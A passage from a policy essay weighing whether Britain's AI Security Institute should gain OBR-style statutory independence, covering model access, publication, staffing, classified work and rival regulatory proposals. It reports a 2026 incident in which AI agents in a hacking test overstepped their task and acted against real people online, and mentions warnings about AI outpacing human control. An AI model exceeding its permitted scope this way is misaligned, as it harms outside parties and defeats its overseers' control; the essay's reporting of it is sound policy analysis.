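This approach has two serious gaps. First, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1 at launch, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations and had no British sales to forbid. Developers may well restrict their most dangerous models in the same way. Second, if an American export order prohibited what a British Act required, the developer would almost certainly obey the American government, which controls its headquarters and most of its business. The request of September 2026 was not an order,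 so a British legal duty would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to refuse it, though they would still have had strong reasons to comply.

A statutory right would therefore be most reliable for models on sale in Britain to which the US government had no objection. AISI has usually got access to those models by asking. The right would be useful if a developer stopped cooperating for commercial reasons, but it would do much less about the interruption that AISI has actually suffered.

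The government has not settled its position. In July 2025, asked in a parliamentary question whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers, his junior minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That policy is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic software, but it does not help testers see a general-purpose model before anyone uses it. By September 2026, Narayan (2026) was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The following month, senior officials admitted to MPs that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to Byrne's summary in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

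### Judging companies that ministers want to attract

The OBR judges the government's own plans, so an unfavourable forecast embarrasses the minister who appoints the forecasters. A technology minister has less reason to mind when AISI finds that a company's model can help a hacker, and the finding may help justify a request for more money. In this respect, AISI needs somewhat less protection from ministers than the OBR does.

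The pressure is more likely to start with a company. Suppose a developer is about to announce a large data centre in Britain when it learns that AISI will publish a poor test result for its newest model. The developer's chief executive phones a minister, who phones AISI. If an Act gave AISI the OBR's discretion, the minister could truthfully tell the company that the decision was AISI's, and some ministers would be glad to be able to say so.

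The company could then phone AISI and hint that it might be slower to share its next model. The OBR's Act offers no protection against this kind of pressure because the OBR does not need it, as the Treasury cannot lawfully withhold the figures that the OBR reasonably needs and cannot move to another country. AISI's non-executives would need to ask about pressure from developers as well as ministers, and AISI would need to keep a log of senior contacts with both. The entries for developers might have to stay confidential until a model's release, since a series of meetings could reveal that a release was coming.

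The government also has a growing financial interest in the industry. The minister who told the Lords about AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable also said the government was putting £500 million directly into British AI companies through its sovereign AI fund, and another £1.1 billion into a plan for AI hardware. If one of those companies built a frontier model, AISI would be testing a product in which its employer had invested, and ministers might care about the result as much as a Chancellor cares about an economic forecast.

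### Secret results and no fixed date

The OBR must publish every report it produces under its main duty. AISI could not follow the same rule, because a full account of a test can help attackers or expose trade secrets. Some tests for weapons risks also draw on classified knowledge, which a careful reader might work out from the test questions.

AISI currently withholds more than dangerous details. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether AISI had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that, for commercial and security reasons, the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models AISI tests or can use, but that AISI aims to publish results where it can. This falls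 well short of the "publicly accountable evaluations" that AISI's founding paper said governments should provide.

Some of this caution is justified before a launch, when even a model's existence may be secret. It is much harder to defend once the model is on sale, because a statement that AISI tested it for three weeks, or never saw it, reveals very little that could help an attacker or a competitor.

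The OBR must say when it has had too little time or information to judge a Budget measure. AISI could have a similar duty to state, soon after each major release, whether it had enough access to reach a view. It could fulfil this duty without the company's cooperation, even where British law did not apply. Developers would have a reason to share models earlier to avoid bad publicity, and customers would know when AISI had not had enough access to a model they were buying. AISI has already done something like this informally. Stan reports that its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1.

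Such statements might make some developers more reluctant to deal with AISI. The risk seems small if a statement only covers access, and larger if it reports a critical finding. A company with a weak product would have good reason not to share it if AISI could publish a damaging result over the company's objections. But if developers could forbid publication, readers would learn only what companies were happy for them to know. A compromise would let developers remove trade secrets and security officials remove dangerous methods, but neither could suppress the overall conclusion.

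Reporting dates would also be harder to set for AI testing. The Chancellor needs a forecast for each Budget, so people know when the OBR will report and would notice if it did not. The nearest equivalent for AISI is a model's release, but the developer chooses that date and may change it at short notice, and AISI could not promise a full report on a model it had received a week earlier.

An annual report would be easier to guarantee. AISI already publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report* and can base much of it on models anyone can buy or download. An Act could require AISI to lay such a report before Parliament every year. Developers could make the report less complete by withholding their newest models, but neither they nor ministers could prevent its publication.

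### Warnings that leave no score

The OBR has earned much of its authority, despite large errors, because anyone can compare its old forecasts with what happened. AISI's most important work is harder to check. It might warn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer might then strengthen the safeguards. If no attack followed, that alone would not show whether the warning had prevented one or had been wrong.

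A missed danger is easier to see. If AISI reports nothing alarming about a model and criminals then use it to shut down a water company, people will ask what the testers missed. This gives a cautious tester a reason to exaggerate risks. Developers might suspect AISI of this, and it would have trouble proving them wrong.

Some of AISI's findings can be checked. Its estimate that models' hacking abilities double every five months is close to a forecast, and can be compared with the results from later models. If AISI reports that a model can complete a task, another evaluator with the same access can repeat the test. If it reports a flaw in a developer's safeguards, the developer can confirm the flaw before repairing it. These checks measure how accurately AISI describes models, the part of its job that most resembles the OBR's. They don't measure whether a dangerous ability would have led to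 real harm.

An external reviewer could make the checks more systematic by choosing some of AISI's past results, including unpublished ones, for a separate team to repeat. This would partly serve the same purpose as the OBR's annual comparison of its forecasts with outcomes. Developers would have to keep their old models available, and the access agreements would have to cover this.

### Who investigates the tester

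The OBR's worst operational mistake let people see a market-sensitive document early. AISI's mistakes can affect people more directly, as it learned in July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

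AISI handled much of the aftermath well. It stopped the tests, told the people affected and published its findings, including a 35-page technical report. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI identified five possible contributing factors in that report. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered an old decision about internet access quickly enough as models improved. In the same account, it called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". Readers would have more reason to believe that description, which may be fair, if it came from somebody else.

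The others who examined the incident were also connected to it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which built the model responsible for most of the behaviour, carried out its own analysis. The National Cyber Security Centre supported AISI's repairs, so if it had later reviewed them, it would have been partly judging its own advice. Narayan told Parliament that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He was being frank about a body he was responsible for, though his government also had an interest in reassuring the public.

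AISI said it intended to ask METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review, and that the two were still agreeing the review's scope. METR has the right skills and no responsibility for the test. But AISI was choosing its own reviewer and helping to decide what the reviewer would examine, and METR needs developers' goodwill for its other work.

After the OBR's Budget documents got out early, its non-executive members led one investigation and the National Cyber Security Centre led another. AISI could do the same for mistakes that affect only itself. When a test affects people outside AISI, aviation is a better example to follow. If an airliner crashes in Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch leads the inquiry, while the airline and the manufacturer supply evidence. AI incidents at public testers are probably too rare to justify a permanent branch.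 An Act could instead require someone other than AISI or its minister to appoint an investigator, and give the investigator a right of access to AISI's records and staff. The investigator would still depend on the developer for access to the model.

Somebody must also decide when dangerous testing can restart. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. It made that decision as part of a department whose ministers could have told it to wait. If AISI had the OBR's complete discretion over methods, it could restart testing whenever it liked, even if security officials thought the repairs inadequate.

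If ministers kept an unlimited power to halt tests, much of the protection would be lost, because a minister could stop an embarrassing test by calling it unsafe. The Act could instead give the power to security officials, or let ministers halt tests for only a few days at a time and require them to publish their reasons.

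## What independence would cost in speed and ministerial backing

AISI has always been part of a government department, and there is a strong case for leaving it there. Ministers announced a taskforce in April 2023 and had a working institute by November. AISI can pay a researcher £145,000 and hire without an open competition. Its staff work with intelligence and defence specialists on tests that few people outside the state could run. When its directors became alarmed about the pace of AI in November 2026, the Prime Minister read their warning to MPs the next day. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every five months, so that length would more than quadruple if a reorganisation distracted AISI for a year. Independence would put these advantages at risk, and nobody has shown that the interference it is meant to prevent has happened.

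Some of these advantages depend on AISI's place inside government much more than others do.

### How long it takes to create a body

Three recent British bodies give an idea of the delay. One is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder with its own Act.

| Body | Start | Able to work | Separate legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce, then AISI | 24 April 2023: government announces the taskforce | 2 November 2023: AISI opens (just over 6 months) | None |
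| OBR | 17 May 2010: Osborne launches the interim office | 14 June 2010: first forecast (4 weeks) | 4 April 2011 (10½ months) |
| ARIA | 19 February 2021: government announces the agency | 25 January 2023: ARIA opens (23 months) | 25 January 2023 (23 months) |

The OBR ended up with the most legal protection but started work fastest, because Osborne did not wait for an Act. It published forecasts in June and on 29 November 2010, before Parliament had finished legislating. The National Audit Office's *Examination of the forecasts prepared by the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2010) covered the November forecasts. Greening (2011), in *Monday 4th April 2011*, told MPs that the relevant parts of the Act had come into force that day, though the House of Commons still had to approve the first Charter. But the OBR had a head start, because the Conservatives had been planning it since 2008.

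ARIA had no interim version. Parliament didn't pass the ARIA Act until February 2022, and the agency took another 11 months to open, partly because ministers' first choice as chief executive withdrew. It opened 34 months after the March 2020 Budget first set money aside for it.

AISI's position is closer to the OBR's than to ARIA's, because AISI already exists. It could keep testing as part of the Cabinet Office while Parliament considered a Bill, then change its legal status on a single day. If its work had to stop for 10½ months, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about four times longer at the current rate. Over ARIA's 23 months, they would become about 24 times longer.

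The institute's leaders would still have to spend some time moving staff, computing contracts and agreements with developers to a new legal body, a few months after the disruption of DSIT's break-up. Developers might use the move to renegotiate what they share.

A Bill for AISI could also take longer than the OBR's did, because MPs could try to add powers to it and some campaigners want a very different body. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, cites the government's promise of a statutory AISI when arguing for a regulator that would license frontier developers and prohibit some AI capabilities. A government that wanted only to protect AISI's findings might be drawn into a much longer debate about whether to regulate the industry.

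So far, though, all of the delay has come before a Bill reached Parliament. Ministers said in January 2025 that they intended to make AISI a statutory body, but nearly 23 months later, in December 2026, they had not introduced a Bill to do it. ARIA took about that long to go from announcement to opening.

### Whether an independent body would work more slowly

Once AISI had its new status, delays to its tests would be more likely to come from the approvals it needed to spend money, sign contracts and fill posts, since the Act itself would not slow testing. A framework document usually sets the limits on what a body can do without approval, and ministers can change it without Parliament. HM Treasury (2011) noted in the OBR's first framework document that it did not convey "any legal powers or responsibilities". Ministers could therefore set generous limits if they wanted AISI to work quickly,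 or tighten them if they were annoyed with it.

An independent AISI would also need its own accounts, audit and procurement, and probably its own secure offices and computer systems. It has about 200 staff, compared with the OBR's 55, so it could bear these costs more easily. It could instead buy some services from the Cabinet Office, as the OBR does from the Treasury.

Appointments can be compared more directly. The government advertised for a new AISI director at the beginning of June 2026, and Henry de Zoete was in the post by 7 September, about three months later. The Treasury left the post of OBR chair empty for nearly three months before opening applications, and MPs consented to a replacement about five months after that. The MPs' veto accounts for only a few weeks of this. Most of the time passed while the Treasury was looking for a candidate, which ministers could choose to do faster.

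### Hiring and pay

Since 2010 the law has required the civil service to recruit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, can make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them.

AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because the researchers it wanted were used to starting a new job within about a week of applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a "class approval". The Commission approves a type of role and AISI's assessment process, which includes several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI can then appoint a limited number of people to such roles without asking about each one, but it reports the appointments to the Commission, which monitors them. The Commission began with a small pilot, expanded it when AISI's reporting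 proved reliable, and has since offered the approach to other organisations.

AISI's parent department, DSIT, could fill less senior jobs by exception without first asking the Civil Service Commission. Departments can give initial approval to these appointments themselves, for up to two years, below the second band of the senior civil service (Civil Service Commission, 2024). DSIT used this power often for AISI. Its *Response* to a freedom of information request states that many of the department's recent exceptions were technical staff with skills the civil service did not have.

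AISI has used the senior version more than any other body. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people whom departments reported between April and October 2025, and 15 of them worked for AISI. Those 15 were temporary civil servants, while the other 18 were on loan from other employers. AISI's 15 included software engineers as well as the heads of testing and alignment, because a high salary can put a post in this band whatever its rank.

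All 15 appointments were for 24 months. If the appointees started around when DSIT reported their appointments, their terms will end between April and October 2027, unless AISI extends their contracts or gives them permanent jobs. A Bill introduced early in 2027 could be going through Parliament while they decide whether to stay.

AISI also pays technical staff more than their civil service grades would permit by adding a technical allowance to their base salary, according to the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert from September 2026. At the lowest level, a researcher gets a base salary of £39,850 and an allowance of at least £25,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, a total of £145,000. The government also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to the employee's pension, about £21,600 a year at the highest level. Cavanaugh and Camilleri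 point out that AISI still offers less than private companies.

How independence affected these freedoms would depend on who employed the staff. As an ordinary NDPB, AISI would employ its own staff outside the civil service, so the requirement for open competition would not apply. It could set its own hiring rules and appoint anyone it liked within a week, and the Commission would no longer supervise its appointments. It could also hire people from any country for its policy and operations jobs, which are currently subject to civil service nationality rules.

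AISI's pay arrangements would be less certain. NDPBs normally have to follow the government's annual pay guidance and get approval for their highest salaries. Officials agreed AISI's allowances for a team inside a department and might be less generous to an outside body, particularly if other NDPBs then asked for the same.

If Parliament copied the OBR's arrangements instead, less would change. The OBR's staff are civil servants, and under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 their pay and conditions need the approval of the Minister for the Civil Service, who is the Prime Minister. AISI would need a class approval in its own name, which the Commission would probably grant because it has already extended the scheme. But the Prime Minister would keep some control over the pay of people whose findings might embarrass the government. Legislation could reduce that control by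 letting AISI set salaries within its total budget.

Some recruits also join for the access to government. AISI tells applicants that it has "direct lines to No. 10", and its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes the need for technical expertise "in the heart of government". Independence might put off researchers who want to influence policy but attract those who are wary of working for politicians. There is no good evidence on which group is larger. METR and other non-profit evaluators hire from the same small pool without offering such access, so it is probably not essential for recruitment.

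### Working with secrets

To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult and which facts are not public. Some of that knowledge is classified. AISI gets help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. *UK AI Security Institute established*, the February 2025 announcement as republished by the defence trade body ADS, also lists the Laboratory for AI Security Research among AISI's partners. *Director AISI*, the institute's June 2026 job advert, includes leading this work and supporting decisions in "time-critical and high-risk contexts" among the director's duties.

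AISI doesn't have to be in the Cabinet Office to do any of this. GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary and the defence laboratory to the Defence Secretary, so the work already crosses departmental boundaries. A non-departmental public body can also do classified work, as AWE does in making Britain's nuclear warheads. Security clearance is granted to individuals, including many employees of private defence companies. Official secrets law covers government contractors, and ministers can extend it to the staff of named public bodies. If AISI had the OBR's Crown status, its staff would remain civil servants and the law would cover them automatically.

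Access to secrets is already limited within AISI. It can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who had just arrived from California would have to wait for clearance, whoever employed them.

The greater risk is that the intelligence agencies would trust AISI less. They share secrets more readily when they are confident that the recipient will not reveal them, even by accident. If ministers could no longer instruct AISI, and AISI had a legal duty to publish, the agencies might send it summaries instead of details or run the most sensitive tests themselves. AWE is not much help as an example here, because it belongs to the Ministry of Defence and does not publish judgements that might embarrass ministers.

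The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers, is a better precedent. The Commissioner is independent of the agencies but has a legal right to see their files. The Commissioner's annual report goes to the Prime Minister, who must publish it but can leave out passages that would harm national security. This works partly because the agencies must cooperate. AISI depends on the agencies' willingness to explain what they know, and a legal right to see documents would only partly secure that.

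Ministers would also lose some ability to coordinate public warnings. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers dated 15 April, told business leaders that new models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported this alongside a newspaper letter from the head of the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyber-attacks than any model it had tested before. Companies therefore got advice on what to do at about the same time as they learned of the threat. An independent AISI could achieve much the same by giving ministers and the cyber centre a few days' notice of its findings, without letting them change anything.

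Some people would not regret a looser connection with defence. The AI Now Institute saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. A tester with weaker ties to the Ministry of Defence would find it easier to report that a model was not safe enough for those uses.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The best evidence that closeness to ministers is valuable comes from three days in November. On Saturday 28 November Burnham asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were about the pace of progress.

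On Sunday AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent him a four-page letter. They wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This was the basis for their tentative warning that AI could outpace human control.

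Self (2026), in *Burnham*, a news report for Politics.co.uk, also quotes the directors as writing that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems, and as warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way. If that warning is right, an adviser who can reach the Prime Minister within a day is much more useful than one who reports once a year.

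On Monday afternoon Burnham read the Liaison Committee two passages from the letter, which his office published the same afternoon. He told the MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and announced an AI Cabinet committee that he would chair. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the wrong hands. According to Byrne's transcript, he suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. That evening he sent the MPs his own two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

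This episode is close to ideal for anyone who wants AISI to stay where it is. Two officials wrote to the head of the government about a technical danger, and within about a day he had understood it, repeated it in public and changed the machinery of government. The officials did not have to wait for a reporting date or persuade a sponsor department to pass on the message.

The letter may have had less influence than the dates suggest. Burnham told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, and he said people in the AI companies had since told him that governments needed to intervene. He had questioned two of those companies' leaders the day before the letter was dated. The directors probably strengthened a position he was already preparing to take, and their letter, which arrived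 the day before the hearing, may have been part of the preparation for it. The episode doesn't show that AISI can change a prime minister's mind in a day, but AISI's closeness still mattered because it could supply an authoritative text when he needed one.

It is also good evidence for independence, because Burnham decided whether the public would see the letter. The Civil Service Code forbids officials to disclose official information without authority, so de Zoete and Burnikell could not properly have published it themselves. Burnham had good reason to release it, because it supported the international agreement he was proposing that day.

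Suppose that, a week before ministers were due to let AI agents handle benefit claims, the directors had instead written that the plan was unsafe. Their letter would have reached Burnham just as quickly. He might have delayed the launch, which would be a success for an inside adviser. Or he might have gone ahead, and claimants would not have known about the warning. Nobody outside government can tell how often this happens, because ministers publish the letters that suit them.

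Burnham's attention did not bring AISI any new powers. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he had asked AI companies to be transparent and had offered them AISI's help with evaluation. Two weeks earlier, MPs had listed the lack of a legal right to see models among the gaps in Britain's arrangements. None of the measures in Burnham's announcement would create that right.

### What ministerial backing is worth

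AISI's leaders attribute its effectiveness partly to its expertise, its access to models and "the authority of the British state". A developer may well respond faster to a body that speaks for the Prime Minister than to an independent laboratory.

That authority has limits, as AISI found in September 2026. AJ Bell reported that Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the House of Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold its latest model from AISI. Later that month AISI lost early access to new models again, this time at the White House's request. Being part of the Cabinet Office did not prevent either interruption. British ministers may have helped to end the second one by lobbying Washington, but they could have lobbied for an independent AISI too, since they would still have needed its findings to protect the country.

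Backing also depends on particular people. AISI lost a direct link to Downing Street when Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs at the end of September, and the Cabinet Office said only that the Prime Minister would get a new AI adviser "in due course". Burnham takes the risks of AI seriously. If his successor thought them exaggerated, AISI's directors could still write to Downing Street but would have no right to tell anyone else what they wrote. Legal independence would matter most under a Prime Minister who did not want to listen, because closeness helps AISI most when the Prime Minister already does.

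### Whether the OBR is heard less

Ministers pay close attention to the OBR even though it is outside the Treasury. In a recruitment notice, the UK government calls the OBR's analysis "key to informing the policy decisions made by ministers" and says the OBR has considerable influence at home and abroad. The main complaint many of its critics made to the Treasury Committee was that Chancellors listen to it too much.

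Chancellors listen to the OBR because they can't easily write a Budget without its forecast. They see drafts for weeks and change their plans in response. Kwarteng showed in 2022 that a minister could refuse the forecast, though he suffered for it. Even an independent body with a serious warning then depended on a minister's decision, much as AISI's directors did in 2026. Parliament has since changed the law for large tax and spending measures.

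Ministers find the OBR's work easier to ignore when they don't need it for a Budget. The Treasury Committee had to ask the government to find time for Parliament to debate the OBR's report on long-term risks. The letter of 29 November had more in common with that report than with a Budget forecast, because it concerned a large and uncertain danger and no deadline forced a response. An independent AISI could therefore expect ministers to use its test results, which they need to defend hospitals and power stations, but it might struggle to interest them in a broader warning. A legal duty on ministers to reply in public would help, though they could still reply without acting.

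MPs, though, would probably hear more from an independent AISI. Under government rules, civil servants who give evidence to a select committee do so on behalf of their ministers, while the OBR's leaders speak for themselves. When AISI gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026, it shared a panel with senior government officials. Being inside government had not made AISI quick to answer MPs. It was slow to respond to the committee's request for a meeting in July and, according to Byrne, then offered a date when the MPs would be away.

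The most lasting drawback of independence may be that AISI would have to give up part of its present job. Its director advises ministers, helps decide what Britain wants from international cooperation on AI, and represents the country abroad. The OBR does nothing comparable, and a tester that also negotiated for the government would struggle to appear independent. These duties would have to stay in the Cabinet Office, along with some of the staff who carry them out.

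If AISI became independent, ministers would still need someone to explain its results to them at short notice. A second technical team for this would compete with AISI for the same scarce specialists, and AISI has only a little over 100 technical staff. It would take fewer specialists if AISI instead lent a few people to the Prime Minister's AI adviser for a year or two at a time. While on loan, they would have to take no part in AISI's decisions about what to publish.

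## Choosing a legal form: the official tests and the rival proposals

Ministers can rename AISI or move it between departments with an announcement, but to turn it into an arm's-length body they would have to follow an official procedure meant to discourage new bodies. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies* tells departments to set one up only "as a last resort", after considering every other way of doing the work. Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 answer in which Anna Turley, a Cabinet Office minister, confirmed that the process had not changed since July 2024.

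### The official tests

The work must also pass at least one of three tests, which the Institute for Government quotes in full. The first is whether the work is a technical function that needs external expertise. Testing frontier models plainly is, but AISI has already brought that expertise into a government department, which weakens the claim that only a separate body could do the job.

The second test is whether the work must be done, and be seen to be done, "with absolute political impartiality". The OBR passes easily, because the governing party wants a good forecast and the opposition would often prefer a bad one. AISI's case is weaker, because parties rarely disagree about whether a model can write malicious software. It is stronger when ministers have a stake in the result, for example because they plan to use the model for benefit claims or have invested public money in its British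 developer.

The best argument for making AISI independent comes from the third test, which covers work that must be done independently of ministers "to establish facts and/or figures with integrity". How well a model can hack is a fact of this kind. AISI has established such facts inside a department for three years without any known interference, which is a fair argument against changing its status, but future ministers may behave differently. AISI's work for ministers on international cooperation would fail this test.

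Even if an independent AISI would pass one of the tests, the department must also show that it has no good alternative. AISI's success inside government makes this harder, because an official applying the rule strictly could say that the current arrangement is a viable alternative.

The Institute for Government thinks the rule itself is wrong. Its report *When should public bodies exist* (2023) calls the guidance "poorly calibrated" to the needs of the modern state and notes that the three tests date from 2010. Elsewhere it blames the "last resort" policy for contributing to some poor decisions, including outsourcing the probation service and abolishing the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of councils. An independent AISI would also have to show periodically that it still passed one of the tests, as existing bodies must.

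*Cabinet Office updates guidance on quango creation ahead of Brexit* (Dunton, 2018) describes a 12-stage process for creating a public body, which begins with a department's policy team. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook Part 2.1* requires the department to write a business case setting out why and how the body would be value for money. Before announcing anything, the department must then get approval from Cabinet Office ministers and from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, who oversees public spending. Because AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, that department would probably both submit the application and decide whether to approve it, alongside the Treasury. If the Prime Minister wanted an independent AISI, only the Treasury would be likely to stand in the way.

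### What an Act did for NHS England

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced on 13 March 2025 that the government would abolish NHS England, which ran the health service in England day to day, and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care. NHS England had the legal protection that supporters of a statutory AISI want. Parliament created it through the Health and Social Care Act 2012, partly to keep ministers out of daily management, and only another Act could formally abolish it.

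The government began dismantling the organisation without waiting for that Act. A new chief executive took over within three weeks to manage the transition, and ministers planned to cut the combined staff of NHS England and the department by about half. Starmer also had a large majority, so Parliament was unlikely to refuse. The 2012 Act guaranteed a debate and a vote and kept NHS England's legal duties in force until Parliament changed them, but it gave little protection to the people who carried out those duties.

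AISI would be more exposed to this than NHS England was, because many of its researchers could find better-paid work within weeks. If a minister announced its abolition, much of the technical staff might leave before MPs voted. A statutory AISI could then still exist in law but have hardly anyone left to test models.

Starmer wanted to return the NHS to democratic control, and by the end of April his government was reviewing every arm's-length body along similar lines. The minister Georgia Gould said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Non-departmental Public Bodies* (2025), that the review was assessing existing bodies and any proposals for new ones against four principles. These were that ministers should directly control policy decisions that affect the public, that the state should avoid duplication, that a need to consult interested groups does not justify a separate body,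 and that some advice should be independent. Gould linked the review to a plan to close or merge bodies or take them back into departments.

An AISI that only tested models would fit these principles fairly well, because its findings would be a form of advice and it would make no decisions that bind the public. Like NHS England, an AISI with the power to ban a model would conflict with the principle that ministers should control such decisions.

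The policy makes new bodies harder to create but does not rule them out. The same government set up an independent regulator for English football by Act of Parliament in July 2025, four months after it announced that it would abolish NHS England.

### The promise of 2024

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cites press reports from that summer indicating that DSIT was drafting a bill to make AISI an arm's-length body and to turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. This was Labour ministers' first plan for AISI. Sixteen companies had made the commitments at a summit in Seoul that May, promising to assess the risks of their frontier models, decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and explain how they would keep risks below that level.

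The best argument for the plan was that companies had already accepted most of what it required. A bill would stop a company from dropping its promises when keeping them became expensive, and an arm's-length AISI could judge the models without taking orders from ministers. The main difficulty was turning the promises into law. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Prime Minister, pointed out that some would not translate easily, and that scientists still disagreed about how to evaluate models. It advised ministers to keep technical details out of the bill and let expert bodies set them later.

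Ministers never introduced the bill. In January 2025 they restated their intention to make AISI a statutory body, and a month later they changed its name and remit without legislation. By the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's programme of legislation, they were promoting a different measure. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) reproduces a Lords debate in which a minister answered calls for AI regulation by pointing to the regulating for growth Bill. The minister said it would let businesses in any industry test new products under controlled conditions, known as a sandbox. That could help a company bring an AI product to market, but it would not change who controls AISI.

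Ministers put AISI's independence in the same bill as new duties for developers, which include some of the world's richest companies. Few people opposed the administrative change to AISI, but it stalled along with the disputed duties. A short bill dealing only with AISI's status would have been easier to pass, though MPs could still have tried to enlarge it.

### An independent tester without powers

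The Tony Blair Institute, working with people from industry, universities and civil society, proposed that Parliament make AISI an independent technical body. It was emphatic that AISI should not become a regulator. AISI would have "operational freedom and limited political control". It would develop better ways to test and monitor models, promote common international methods, and help other organisations check developers' safety practices.

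Under this plan companies would remain responsible for showing that their products were safe, and could pay private evaluators to check them using methods AISI had helped to develop. AISI would not carry out every test the law required, but it would still test models when this advanced the science. It would also share relevant findings with the regulators of particular industries and the public, while protecting trade secrets.

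The case for this arrangement rests on trust. The Tony Blair Institute compared AISI with two respected measurement bodies that don't regulate anyone, the National Physical Laboratory in Britain and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States. These examples show that a technical body can earn respect without powers to punish, but they don't show that it needs to be independent of government. The British government owns the National Physical Laboratory, and the American institute is part of the Department of Commerce.

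A better example is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' health records. The Guardian has a legal basis separate from the health department and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. Organisations therefore get advice from someone who cannot fine them, though they know the Information Commissioner's Office can.

The Tony Blair Institute also pointed to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government created in 2018 and was supposed to make independent, but never did. The centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and the institute believed that staying in government had made it less effective. The institute offered no measure of the lost effectiveness, so the example is weak evidence that independence improves results. It is better evidence that a promise of independence can easily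 lapse. AISI has since followed much the same path, as its name and department have changed but Parliament has not passed an Act to make it independent.

An independent AISI without powers could know less than it does now, because it would still need developers' permission to see unreleased models and might lose some of the ministerial backing that helps it get that permission. To address this, the Tony Blair Institute proposed placing legal duties on the best-resourced developers and having a body other than AISI enforce them. Its contributors disagreed about timing. Some thought a new regulator should come later, in a separate bill, with ministers perhaps holding powers until then.

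They also suggested that developers might help pay for safety testing, as companies do in many regulated industries. This would protect AISI from a Treasury cut but could make it more dependent on the companies it tests. A compulsory levy, set by law and collected by the Treasury, would be much safer than voluntary payments that a company could stop after a bad result.

### Powers to license or stop a model

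ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes the biggest change to AISI, which would become a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 calculations in total. A data centre would need another if its computers could perform more than 10^17 calculations a second. A company building an application on a licensed model would need the third, which it would get automatically if the application did not add significantly to the model's abilities.

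A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds, with help from scientific advisers, and could order a company to shut a model down. Regardless of a model's size, ControlAI would prohibit AI that surpasses people at general tasks, AI that escapes its permitted environment, and the use of AI to develop or improve other AI.

ControlAI has a strong point about the present arrangement. If AISI found that a model could help someone start an epidemic and the developer released it anyway, AISI could only warn people. Publishing a test result does not stop a determined company, and nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are on the internet.

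But the proposal would cover many more organisations than the largest developers. A data centre just above the licensing threshold would have roughly the computing power of 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which a university could afford. Even running nonstop at full speed, it would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 calculations that trigger a training licence. ControlAI could answer that the computing licence exists to stop people from hiding a large training run by splitting it across many small sites, and it could raise the threshold while keeping the licence.

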